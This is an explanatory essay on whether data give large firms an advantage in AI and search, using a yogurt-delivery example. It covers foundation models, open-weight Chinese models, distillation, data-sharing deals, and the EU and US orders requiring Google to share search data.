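Small firms can catch up by adopting AI only if they can get AI that works without a large firm's data. Foundation models make this easier. These are large models that their makers train once on broad data, such as web pages and books, and that many firms can then rent or adapt for their own tasks. A retailer with five shops can use a model that has learned from far more text than a chain with a thousand shops could collect. Such a model is the kind of processed data that Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes expected to help firms with little AI of their own.

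### Three ways to sort complaints

Suppose a company that delivers yogurt boxes gets 300 complaints a year by email. It wants software to sort them into late deliveries, damaged packaging, spoiled yogurt and allergic reactions. The numbers of examples below are invented.

The company could train a model from scratch. Staff would label old complaints by category, and the model would start with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. It would have to learn from the labelled emails alone what each category covers and that "arrived warm" and "left in the sun" mean similar things. If training took 50,000 examples, the company would need more than 160 years to collect them.

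Fine-tuning starts from a foundation model instead. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, so its parameters already reflect which phrases have similar meanings. The company then trains it further on perhaps 1,000 of its own labelled complaints, which adjusts the parameters to the company's categories. The company would have that many complaints after a little over three years.

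Prompting needs no further training, so the model's parameters don't change and the company can start on its first day of business. When a complaint arrives, the company's software sends the model an instruction that describes the categories, gives a few complaints already sorted and ends with the new one. The model predicts what should come next, which is the name of a category.

Large firms also build on other companies' models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb chose to adapt another company's model even though it handles about 90 million cases a year.

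### What a firm's own records still add

A rented model can't supply facts that only the firm has. If a customer writes that "the same thing happened again", the software needs her earlier complaints. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software looks up the relevant records and adds them to the prompt. These records are input data, and a small firm already has them for its own customers.

Data on past outcomes is harder to replace. Suppose the yogurt company wants to predict which unhappy customers will cancel. Web text contains general information about angry emails but nothing about how this company's customers behaved after a refund. It also lacks data on how many pots a particular shop sells on a hot Saturday. A foundation model should therefore narrow the gap between large and small firms more in tasks that depend on general knowledge of language than in tasks that depend on local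 facts.

The company also needs labelled complaints to measure the model's accuracy. If it checks 200 and the model gets 90% right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2 percentage points. The company couldn't reliably tell this model from one that is right 92% of the time. A chain that checked 5,000 complaints would have a standard error of about 0.4 points.

Rare cases are a bigger problem because a small sample can miss them entirely. If one complaint in 1,000 reports an allergic reaction, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, warn that when systems need less data to perform well, firms may deploy them sooner and then encounter unusual cases that were missing from their small data sets.

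### Who gains when models need fewer examples

The main subject of that paper is what happens to competition when machine learning becomes more data-efficient, meaning that it performs better with the same amount of data. If f(d) is a system's performance with d examples, an advance might change it to

f(d + c) or f(a × d).

The first form is like giving every firm *c* extra examples. Tucker and colleagues think this may describe transfer learning, in which training on one source of data improves performance on another task, as with foundation models. The second form multiplies the usefulness of each example by *a*, which might happen if firms chose their examples better.

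Either kind of advance has an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that firms need less data to reach a given level of performance, so firms with little data can enter the market. The performance effect is that every firm, including the leaders, gets better predictions from the data it already has.

The table shows the reducible error, in percentage points, for the earlier firms with 10,000 and a million examples. It uses a learning exponent of 0.3.

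| Advance | Small firm | Large firm | Large firm's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 | 0.63 | 1.88 |
| Worth 40,000 extra examples to each firm | 1.55 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Makes each example five times as useful | 1.55 | 0.39 | 1.16 |

The large firm's lead in accuracy shrinks in both cases, but the large firm may still gain more money. Suppose each firm receives as many complaints a year as it has examples. With either advance, the small firm makes about 96 fewer mistakes a year. The large firm makes about 74 fewer if the advance works like extra examples, but about 2,400 fewer if it makes each example more useful.

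Tucker and colleagues give this as one reason leaders may benefit more, since firms with a lot of data usually also have many products and customers. Another reason is that some uses become possible only above a certain level of performance. If the yogurt company will let software pay refunds automatically only when reducible error is below 0.5 points, then of the two firms in the table's last row, only the large one can automate refunds.

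As with the collision-warning software, small improvements can be valuable when a system is already close to perfect. A system that is right 99% of the time completes an average of 99 tasks before its first mistake, while one that is right 99.9% of the time completes 999.

The paper is less convincing about the demand for data. It argues that an extra record becomes less valuable if an advance works like added examples, but more valuable if the advance multiplies the usefulness of each record. The second claim doesn't hold for every learning curve. With the exponent of 0.3 used here, making records five times as useful reduces the value of the next record by about 38%, because there is less error left to remove. Firms might then care less about collecting or guarding data than the paper suggests.

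Tucker and colleagues also leave out computing costs and assume that every firm can use the same algorithms. But a firm that rents a model has to pay a provider, whose algorithms may be better than anyone else's.

### Has the advantage moved to the model makers?

If every yogurt company rents the same model, it gives none of them an advantage over the others. The model's maker could take much of the benefit by charging a high price, but only if competing developers can't make an equally good one. They might lack the data, the computing power, the methods or a way to reach customers.

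Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Better text reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

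But anyone could download the text. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Later collections came from far more of the web, with software picking out the most useful pages. The experiment therefore shows the value of finding and selecting text, but not that a company needs private user records. Large models may also gain less from careful selection. The experiment's biggest training runs used 10^19 operations, about ten million times fewer than 10^26.

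Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, used that larger figure on 4 December 2026. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms but still considered computing power essential. The largest models may have used more than 10^26 operations. McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so its figures may not be typical.

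His account and Patel and Han's results are compatible if better algorithms include better ways of choosing data. Both suggest that know-how matters a great deal. Know-how spreads when engineers change jobs or publish, but a small company may get little from it. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help more as training gets larger. In his invented example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run but by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times bigger.

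Pre-training is also only the first stage of training a model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026, published by Anthropic) describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. The model attempts tasks and training rewards good attempts, so its maker needs suitable tasks and a way to score the answers, neither of which a collection of web pages provides.

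Market shares suggest that reaching customers is a separate advantage. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 61.3% of the chatbot market, Google's Gemini had 14.6% and Microsoft's Copilot had 12.6%, according to figures that Abbott and Marar take from the marketing firm First Page Sage. Copilot and ChatGPT were both built on OpenAI's GPT models, so the model alone can't explain why ChatGPT's share was almost five times as large. Microsoft's existing customers weren't enough to close the gap, which is probably due in part to ChatGPT's fame and people's habits.

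### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model limits what other model makers can charge, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Suppose an open-weight model misclassifies three in 100 complaints and a rented one misclassifies two. If each mistake costs $5, a company with 10,000 complaints a year avoids $500 of mistakes by using the rented model. Renting is therefore worthwhile only if it costs at most $500 a year more than running the open-weight model.

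Free models have improved quickly. *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (Abbott, 2026) cites Stanford University's finding that the gap between the best closed and open-weight models on some tests fell from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. The cost of running a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in roughly two years. These figures are old for a fast-moving field, but newer evidence also suggests that free models are catching up. In September 2026, a US developer reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

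In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another congressional committee investigated why American companies use Chinese models. They found that the models are cheap, easy to customise and close to the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the main examples of companies using them are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

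DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS reports that neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid the developers anything. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how widely firms use such models, and job advertisements are also an imperfect one. None of the three companies is small, so their experience is better evidence that firms can do without their own foundation models than that small firms are catching up with large ones.

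Low prices may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese developers were making heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A firm can keep running a model it has already downloaded, but it may have to pay for the next version or switch. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model in a larger system could take six months. The committees want the government to support American alternatives, so they had a reason to stress the risks of dependence.

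### What models can learn from other models

Open-weight models may have caught up partly through distillation, training one model on another's outputs. The yogurt company could do this on a small scale by paying for a large, powerful model to sort 50,000 emails, then using the answers to train a small model that is cheaper to run. The company's staff would not have to label the emails, but the small model would also learn the large model's mistakes. If the large model regularly classed swollen lids as damaged packaging when the yogurt had spoiled, the small one would probably do the same.

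According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models on a large scale. The committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on this. If the committee is right, a firm will find it hard to protect a lead in data or methods while customers can use its model, because the model's answers reveal part of what the firm has learned. But followers need a leader to copy, and the leader can try to block them.

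Distillation is one use of synthetic data, which are examples that a model generates. They can help when there is a reliable way to check them. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, improved by playing against itself, which worked because the rules determine who wins. A language model could write 10,000 complaints about yogurt, but a firm couldn't learn from them how many lids leaked last week.

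*Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) presents an economic model of what happens as AI produces more of the data that later AI learns from. It puts the quality of AI-generated data, meaning how much new information each item adds, at 8% of the quality of human data. At that rate, 100 generated items would add roughly as much new information as eight from people. The figure is based on studies of models trained repeatedly on AI output, most of them from 2023 and early 2024. It is a poor guide to the value of data that a weak model learns from a stronger one, or of examples that somebody has checked.

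Radsch argues that synthetic data won't make competitors equal, because good synthetic data require a good model, and training that model required a lot of real data. The first company to build such a model does need that data, but a later one may be able to rent or download the model instead of collecting all the original data itself.

### Do a billion users create a new feedback loop?

More than a billion people now use AI, and their conversations with chatbots could help the largest services the way clicks help Google. A conversation record shows what a person asked, what the chatbot answered and what the person wrote next. If people often reject one kind of answer and accept another, the company can train its next model to give the second kind more often.

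Conversations can be harder to interpret than clicks. Someone who stops writing may have got what she wanted or given up. A programmer who pastes in an error message gives a clearer signal, so usage data may be more useful for coding than for advice. A chatbot can also use a person's earlier conversations to give her better answers, which creates a switching cost.

Radsch treats the feedback loop as an established source of power but doesn't measure how much usage data improve a model. Abbott and Marar reply that people don't value a chatbot for its number of users, as they would a social network. A data feedback loop can work even if they don't, because data from more users can improve the product. People don't choose Google for its number of users either, but Abbott and Marar accept that data from those users improve its results. They also accept that feedback from more people may improve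 a chatbot.

Chinese open-weight models provide some indirect evidence that a company can nearly catch up with its rivals without seeing how all its users behave. A developer that gives its models away loses many records of how people use them. Airbnb, for example, runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States and has no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so Alibaba doesn't automatically receive Airbnb's support conversations. Chinese developers have still come close to the best American models. The evidence is weaker if they trained their models on American models' answers, a technique called distillation, because those answers would reflect what American companies had learned from their own users.

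A direct test would repeat the Cliqz experiment with a chatbot's logs, but neither Radsch nor Abbott and Marar cite one.

### Two opposing cases about data

The disagreement over chat logs is part of a wider dispute about whether data protect the largest AI companies. Abbott and Marar work at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and published their paper in a law journal. Radsch directs a journalism centre at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and wrote hers as a working paper for a conference. Each paper takes the position one would expect given where its authors work.

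Abbott and Marar's best evidence is OpenAI, a start-up that built the leading chatbot even though Google could draw on data from billions of users. By November 2024, 17 organisations had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Firms therefore did not need large stores of user data to enter the market or even to lead it.

Their description of the market as "fiercely competitive" is harder to reconcile with their own figures. The three largest shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 0.41, higher than the 0.30 for the four yogurt chains in the first section. A concentrated market can still be competitive if newcomers keep improving, but entry at the top has been expensive. Microsoft invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI. Abbott and Marar treat the price of data as an ordinary capital cost. They would call a cost a barrier only if consumers would be better off under a policy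 meant to remove it. A cost could therefore keep out most newcomers without meeting their definition, so part of the disagreement is about what "barrier" means.

Radsch divides data into four layers: a company's own records, data it licenses, material it collects from the web, and synthetic data. She argues that these layers reinforce one another, especially when one company controls how data pass between its products. Google has 15 services with more than 500 million users each. It can train its models on YouTube, where people upload over 500 hours of video a minute, and it has told other companies that training on YouTube videos would break the site's terms.

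Even so, ChatGPT had about four times Gemini's share at the end of 2025. Radsch also points to technology companies' trillion-dollar valuations as evidence that the benefits of data build on themselves, but investors could have many other reasons to value those companies highly. She acknowledges that exclusive licences between AI companies and data owners are extremely rare, and she thinks licensed data are unlikely to decide who wins as long as that remains true.

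Her case is stronger on whether future entrants will get the same data as earlier ones. OpenAI and its first rivals collected much of their text when few websites tried to stop them. Since then, the social networks X and Reddit have restricted access, and Reddit has sold its data to Google and OpenAI in deals worth $60 million. Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of web traffic, has begun to block AI companies' collection software by default. Abbott and Marar count X's model Grok among those trained on public data, but according to a source they cite, the data included posts on X, which now limits how other AI developers can use those posts.

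Google has another advantage because many website owners fear that if they refuse its AI products, they will appear lower in its search results. They risk little by refusing a start-up. Google and Microsoft can also promise to cover business customers' costs if somebody sues over copyright, which a small developer usually can't afford to do. This second advantage comes from money, but it helps them win customers and so collect more data.

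A company that starts now can build on open-weight models and older public collections of text, but it may not be able to collect this week's web pages. Recent pages hardly matter for sorting complaints about yogurt, but they matter much more for a chatbot that answers questions about the news. This is one reason access to Google's search data has become important to chatbot makers.

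## Requiring large firms to share data

Data are non-rival, so a chatbot maker could learn from Google's search records without using them up. But sharing the records would hurt Google if they made the chatbot a better substitute for its search engine. A grocery chain keeps its sales history from the shop across the road for the same reason. Governments therefore have to decide whether to make large firms share data, and the European Union and a US court have both ordered Google to do so.

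### What wider use could add

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm learns from its own data and from whatever other firms release. The amount of useful data it has is proportional to

αx + (1 − α)x̃N,

where N is the number of firms, x is the share of its own data that a firm uses, and x̃ is the share it releases to others. α is the weight of a firm's own data compared with everyone else's.

Suppose 100 similar grocers use all their own data and α is 0.5. If none of them shares, the expression equals 0.5. If they all share everything, it equals 50.5, so each grocer has 101 times as much useful data from the same sales. Jones and Tonetti put η, the importance of data in production, between 0.03 and 0.14. With the same workers, full sharing would raise output by about 15% at the low end of that range and more than double it at the high end. Sharing only a tenth of the data would achieve about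 half of the 15% gain.

These figures are probably too high for grocers, because in the model more data always help, whereas real forecasts eventually stop improving.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the obstacle to sharing is that a firm's risk of being displaced by a competitor rises with the square of the share of its data it releases, so releasing twice as much makes it four times as likely to lose its market. They would therefore let consumers own the data. A shopper doesn't care which grocer survives, so she can sell her purchase history to all of them and weigh the payment against her privacy. In the model, this comes close to the best possible outcome, partly because consumers can't promise to sell to only one firm. If they could, a large firm might pay them for exclusive access.

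A complete ban on sharing would protect privacy, but in the model it also makes the economy poorer and slows its long-run growth.

### Deals between competitors

Competitors can sometimes design a data-sharing deal that removes the fear of losing customers. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* proposes a pool that gives firms different amounts of data. The firm that contributes the most gets everything in the pool, and each of the others gets just enough to improve its accuracy by the same percentage. If pooling raises the largest hotel-booking site's success rate from 40% to 44%, a site that started at 20% gets enough data to reach 22%. Both sites make more sales without taking customers from each other.

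A firm might cheat by hiding some of its data to hold its rivals back, but it would then get less from the pool. The researchers prove that a firm does not benefit from hiding data as long as returns to data diminish. In their tests, where returns did not always diminish, a firm that was the only one to hide data gained at most 0.04%.

The tests used hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia. The researchers divided 20,000 bookings among two to ten imaginary firms, which had to predict which of 100 types of hotel a customer would book. Pooling their data raised the firms' profits by between 8% and 68%. Firms gained more when the task was harder, with one guess at the right type instead of five, and when they started with similar amounts of data.

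A dominant firm has little reason to join, since the pool adds little to what it already has. The tests don't show how little such a firm would gain, because no firm in them held more than 62.5% of the data. The deal also keeps the firms' relative market shares the same by design, so it can't help a small firm catch up with a large one.

A data-sharing deal that benefits every firm can still fail if some of them would do better by leaving. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* finds that whether this happens depends on how customers choose between firms. Suppose three grocers have equally useful data, and all customers go to whichever predicts best. Two of them can share data with each other, shut out the third and take half the market each. The third can't tempt either of them away, because a grocer that switched partners would still have to split the market.

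If less accurate firms also get some customers, the third grocer can offer the first all its data in return for a little of the first grocer's. The first becomes the most accurate of the three, the third wins a few customers, and the second loses out. In such markets there may be no data-sharing arrangement that every group of firms would want to keep.

Having all firms share all their data is fairly close to a stable deal. In a simple version of the model with many firms, where market share is proportional to accuracy, no group could leave and raise every member's share by more than about 21%. The researchers also show that a stable deal exists if firms that share data split their revenue equally. But grocers that split their revenue would have little reason to compete for each other's customers, so this arrangement could do more harm than the lack of sharing.

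An independent data seller may also restrict access, even though it has no customers of its own to protect. Suppose 100 grocers would each pay $1,000 for a data set if all of them can buy it, but $2,000 if only 60 can. The seller earns $100,000 by selling to everyone and $120,000 by selling to 60.

*Data and Inequality* gives one reason why buyers might pay more for data when fewer of them have it. Firms in its model use data to decide how much equipment to rent before they know how profitable they will be. As more firms do this, they drive up the price of the inputs that informed firms use most, which makes the data less valuable to each of them. A monopoly seller of data sells to every firm if replacing workers with equipment is moderately easy, but shuts some firms out if it is very hard or very easy.

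### When a sharing rule helps customers

A government can require firms to share data, but the effect depends on which firms have to share. To show why, the table applies three rules to the yogurt-box example based on Hagiu and Wright's model. The incumbent has one year of data, the entrant has none, and the entrant's better yogurt gives it an edge of $10 a year. The last column shows each customer's gain compared with buying a box at cost from an incumbent with no data.

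| Rule | Entrant's profit per customer, in today's money | Customer's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | $295 | $40 every year |
| Only the incumbent shares | $361 | $40 every year |
| Both firms always share | $100 | $40, then $60, then $70 from the third year |

When only the incumbent shares, the entrant no longer has to sell its first boxes below cost, so it earns $66 more. Customers are no better off, because the incumbent's box still stops improving. The rule has a larger effect when the entrant would otherwise lose. With an edge of $5, for example, the entrant could win the market only if it had the incumbent's data.

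When both firms share, the incumbent's box keeps improving too, so the entrant can't charge more as it learns. Customers then get the full benefit of learning, as long as the entrant still enters. If developing the better yogurt cost $200 per customer, the entrant would go ahead under the first two rules but not under the third.

A sharing rule can also weaken competition before any firm has a lead. If the winner will have to share the data it gets from early customers, firms have less reason to offer those customers discounts. Early customers then pay more, although later ones may pay less.

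This matters less for search engines, which already charge users nothing. The tipping model of Prüfer and Schottmüller, in which prices are fixed, gives a stronger case for sharing. If both firms in the earlier example had data on every customer, each would pay 0.02 for the same improvement, instead of 0.036 for the larger firm and 0.084 for the smaller one. The larger firm's lower innovation costs would then no longer force the smaller firm to give up.

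### What Google must share in Europe

The Digital Markets Act is an EU law that puts special duties on very large online platforms. Since March 2024 it has required Google to share data with other search engines on what people search for, which results they see and what they click. Google must offer fair terms and anonymise its users' personal data.

Google opened a programme to license such data the day before the duty took effect, but hardly anyone used it. In *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the European Commission blames the terms, which excluded AI chatbots and removed between 90% and 100% of distinct search queries from the data. On 16 July 2026, the Commission issued a binding decision that set out what Google has to do instead. The decision did not find that Google had broken the law, and it imposed no fine.

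The table compares the two sets of terms. Most details of the older programme come from *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press account of the Commission's reasoning.

| Term | Google's programme from 2024 | EU decision of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Only those that at least 30 signed-in users had typed in identical words within 13 months | All except unusually long ones, those with rare terms and those from very small groups of users |
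| Age of data | About 4.5 months on average, with a new release each quarter | Daily records, at least seven days old |
| Location | Country | The EU's smallest standard statistical regions |
| Behaviour | Clicks | Clicks and other actions on the results page |
| AI chatbots | Not eligible | Eligible if they offer web search |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years for each recipient |

Google must also supply each search's language and device type, the web addresses of the unpaid results that users saw, and the position of each result on the page. It doesn't have to reveal its algorithm. Recipients may use the data only to improve their search services. They may not train general-purpose AI models on the data, use it for advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results.

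The price covers Google's extra costs of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the capital required. Google had wanted a price based on the data's value. A cost-based price stops Google from pricing rivals out. Such a price could also weaken a firm's incentive to collect data, but Google collects these records anyway to run its own search engine. If Google can show that its own use of the data doesn't cover the cost of collecting them, it may charge more, though not to small and medium-sized firms.

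The rule for dividing costs is less favourable to small engines. All recipients split the shared yearly costs equally. If those costs are €6 million and six companies take the data, each pays €1 million. That is 2 cents per user for a chatbot with 50 million users, but €20 per user for an engine with 50,000.

To get the data, a search engine must have at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU. It must also have operated there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. These conditions exclude companies that only want the data, but also the smallest engines, which have the least data of their own. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) names OpenAI, which already leads the chatbot market, as one of the companies that could benefit.

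### Why the filter for rare searches matters

Google's old filter removed the rare searches that a small rival most needed, since these accounted for nearly all of Google's lead over Cliqz. Suppose 29 people type "can goat yogurt go in the freezer" into Google over 13 months. An engine with a hundredth of Google's traffic would see that question about once in four years, so it could hardly learn the answer from its own users, and the old filter kept it from learning the answer from Google's data.

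Removing 90% of distinct queries can remove far less than 90% of searches. If 1,000 people type the same query and nine others each type a unique one, dropping the nine rare queries removes 90% of distinct queries but less than 1% of searches. The actual share of searches lost was probably much larger than 1%, since queries made fewer than 100 times a year account for about 39% of searches on Bing.

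But rare searches are also the most likely to identify people. Someone might search for her own name, then her street, then a disease. Anyone who could see that the same person made all three searches would learn something private about her.

The European Commission tries to prevent this in three main steps. Google first removes names, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can easily tell which searches came from the same person. It then drops searches that are very long or contain rare terms, such as passwords, street addresses and most people's full names. Finally, it makes the remaining details less precise, or drops searches, until every user is in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. For 95% of users the group has at least 29,000 people.

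The question about goat yogurt would probably pass this filter, because all its words are common. A search for an obscure medicine or a small manufacturer might not, so rivals will still lose some useful data.

### Google's objections and its appeal

Google objects in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that people's private searches would go to firms they have never heard of, with too little anonymisation and without their knowledge or consent. It also warns of risks to trade secrets and national security.

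The privacy objection has some force. Hiding a user among many people with the same location and device gives little protection if the words of a search reveal who typed it, so privacy depends heavily on the filter for rare terms. The Commission supplements these technical measures with rules for recipients, who must keep the data separate from their other records, promise not to identify anyone and pass an independent audit before they get access, another within six months and then one every year. Privacy therefore also depends on whether every recipient follows the rules.

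Users also have no say in whether Google passes on their searches, and they receive no payment, so the order is quite different from the consumer ownership that Jones and Tonetti favour. However, Google has a commercial reason to prefer strict anonymisation, and its own method protected privacy by removing much of what made the data useful. The Commission will review the rules every two years and can change them sooner if new tests show that the anonymisation is too weak.

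Google challenged the decision at the EU's General Court in late September 2026, along with a separate order about AI services on Android phones, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. It also asked the court to suspend the data-sharing order while the case continues. By early December there was no report of a ruling on that request. Unless the court suspends the order, Google must start sharing data in January 2027, the date given in the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

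Whether or not the court suspends the order, its decision could do damage that a later judgment can't fully repair. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports Google's side. If a recipient leaked people's searches, no court could make them private again. But if the order is suspended and the case takes years, rivals will lose time they could have used to improve, and some may close.

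### The US order

The American order came from a court case about past conduct. After finding that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in September 2025 that the company must give competitors some of its search data and supply them with search results to show their own users. A new engine could use those results for searches it can't yet answer well, instead of returning empty pages as Cliqz sometimes did. The judge refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

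Both sides have appealed. techyes' *Google search monopoly ruling appeal* reports that the US government and a group of states want stronger measures. Google objects in particular to sharing data with makers of AI chatbots, which it says "did not even exist during the relevant period" and are succeeding without its help. This objection is reasonable if data sharing is meant to compensate the firms that Google harmed, but weaker if it is meant to restore competition, because chatbots may now be the most likely challengers.

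In May 2026 the trial court refused to pause Google's data-sharing duties during the appeal, but Google may ask again once a competitor is ready to receive the data (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026). In early October, Google urged the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). If Google wins, the American sharing order loses its legal basis. The European order would remain, because it is based on Google's size and role, not on proof that Google broke competition law.

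### What results would count as evidence

If Google starts sharing its search data, researchers will be able to test how much its advantage depends on them. The most direct test would be to have another search engine answer the same searches with and without Google's data and ask people to rate the results, as in the Cliqz experiment. A large improvement on rare searches would support the argument that data give Google an advantage. Little change in the ratings, after the engine had had time to retrain its algorithm, would count against it. Researchers would first have to check that anonymisation hadn't removed most of the useful searches.

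Changes in market share would show whether better search results win customers. Allcott and colleagues expect that better results would win Bing very few customers. If a small engine's results improved a lot but its share stayed the same after several years, data would matter for accuracy, but habit and default settings would be more likely explanations for Google's dominance.

A rise in the engine's share would be harder to interpret, because other things are changing too. PPC Land reports that a University of Antwerp analysis found earlier measures under the Digital Markets Act had moved about six million EU users to Firefox, while Google kept about 90% of searches. Researchers could compare the engine's growth inside and outside the EU, but only if the engine kept the benefits of Google's data out of its service outside the EU.

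The first programme attracted almost nobody because of what Google had removed. The new one could fail because of the cost of audits or the minimum number of users, so few applications wouldn't show that the data are worthless.

The time limits could also show how much Google's advantage depends on new data. Recipients get data that are at least a week old, so their results should improve less for breaking news than for lasting questions such as how to freeze yogurt. Each recipient also loses access after five years. If its results stay good after that, temporary access was enough to make it a serious competitor. If they get worse, Google's advantage comes from the constant flow of new searches, and a rival would need either continued access or many more users of its own.
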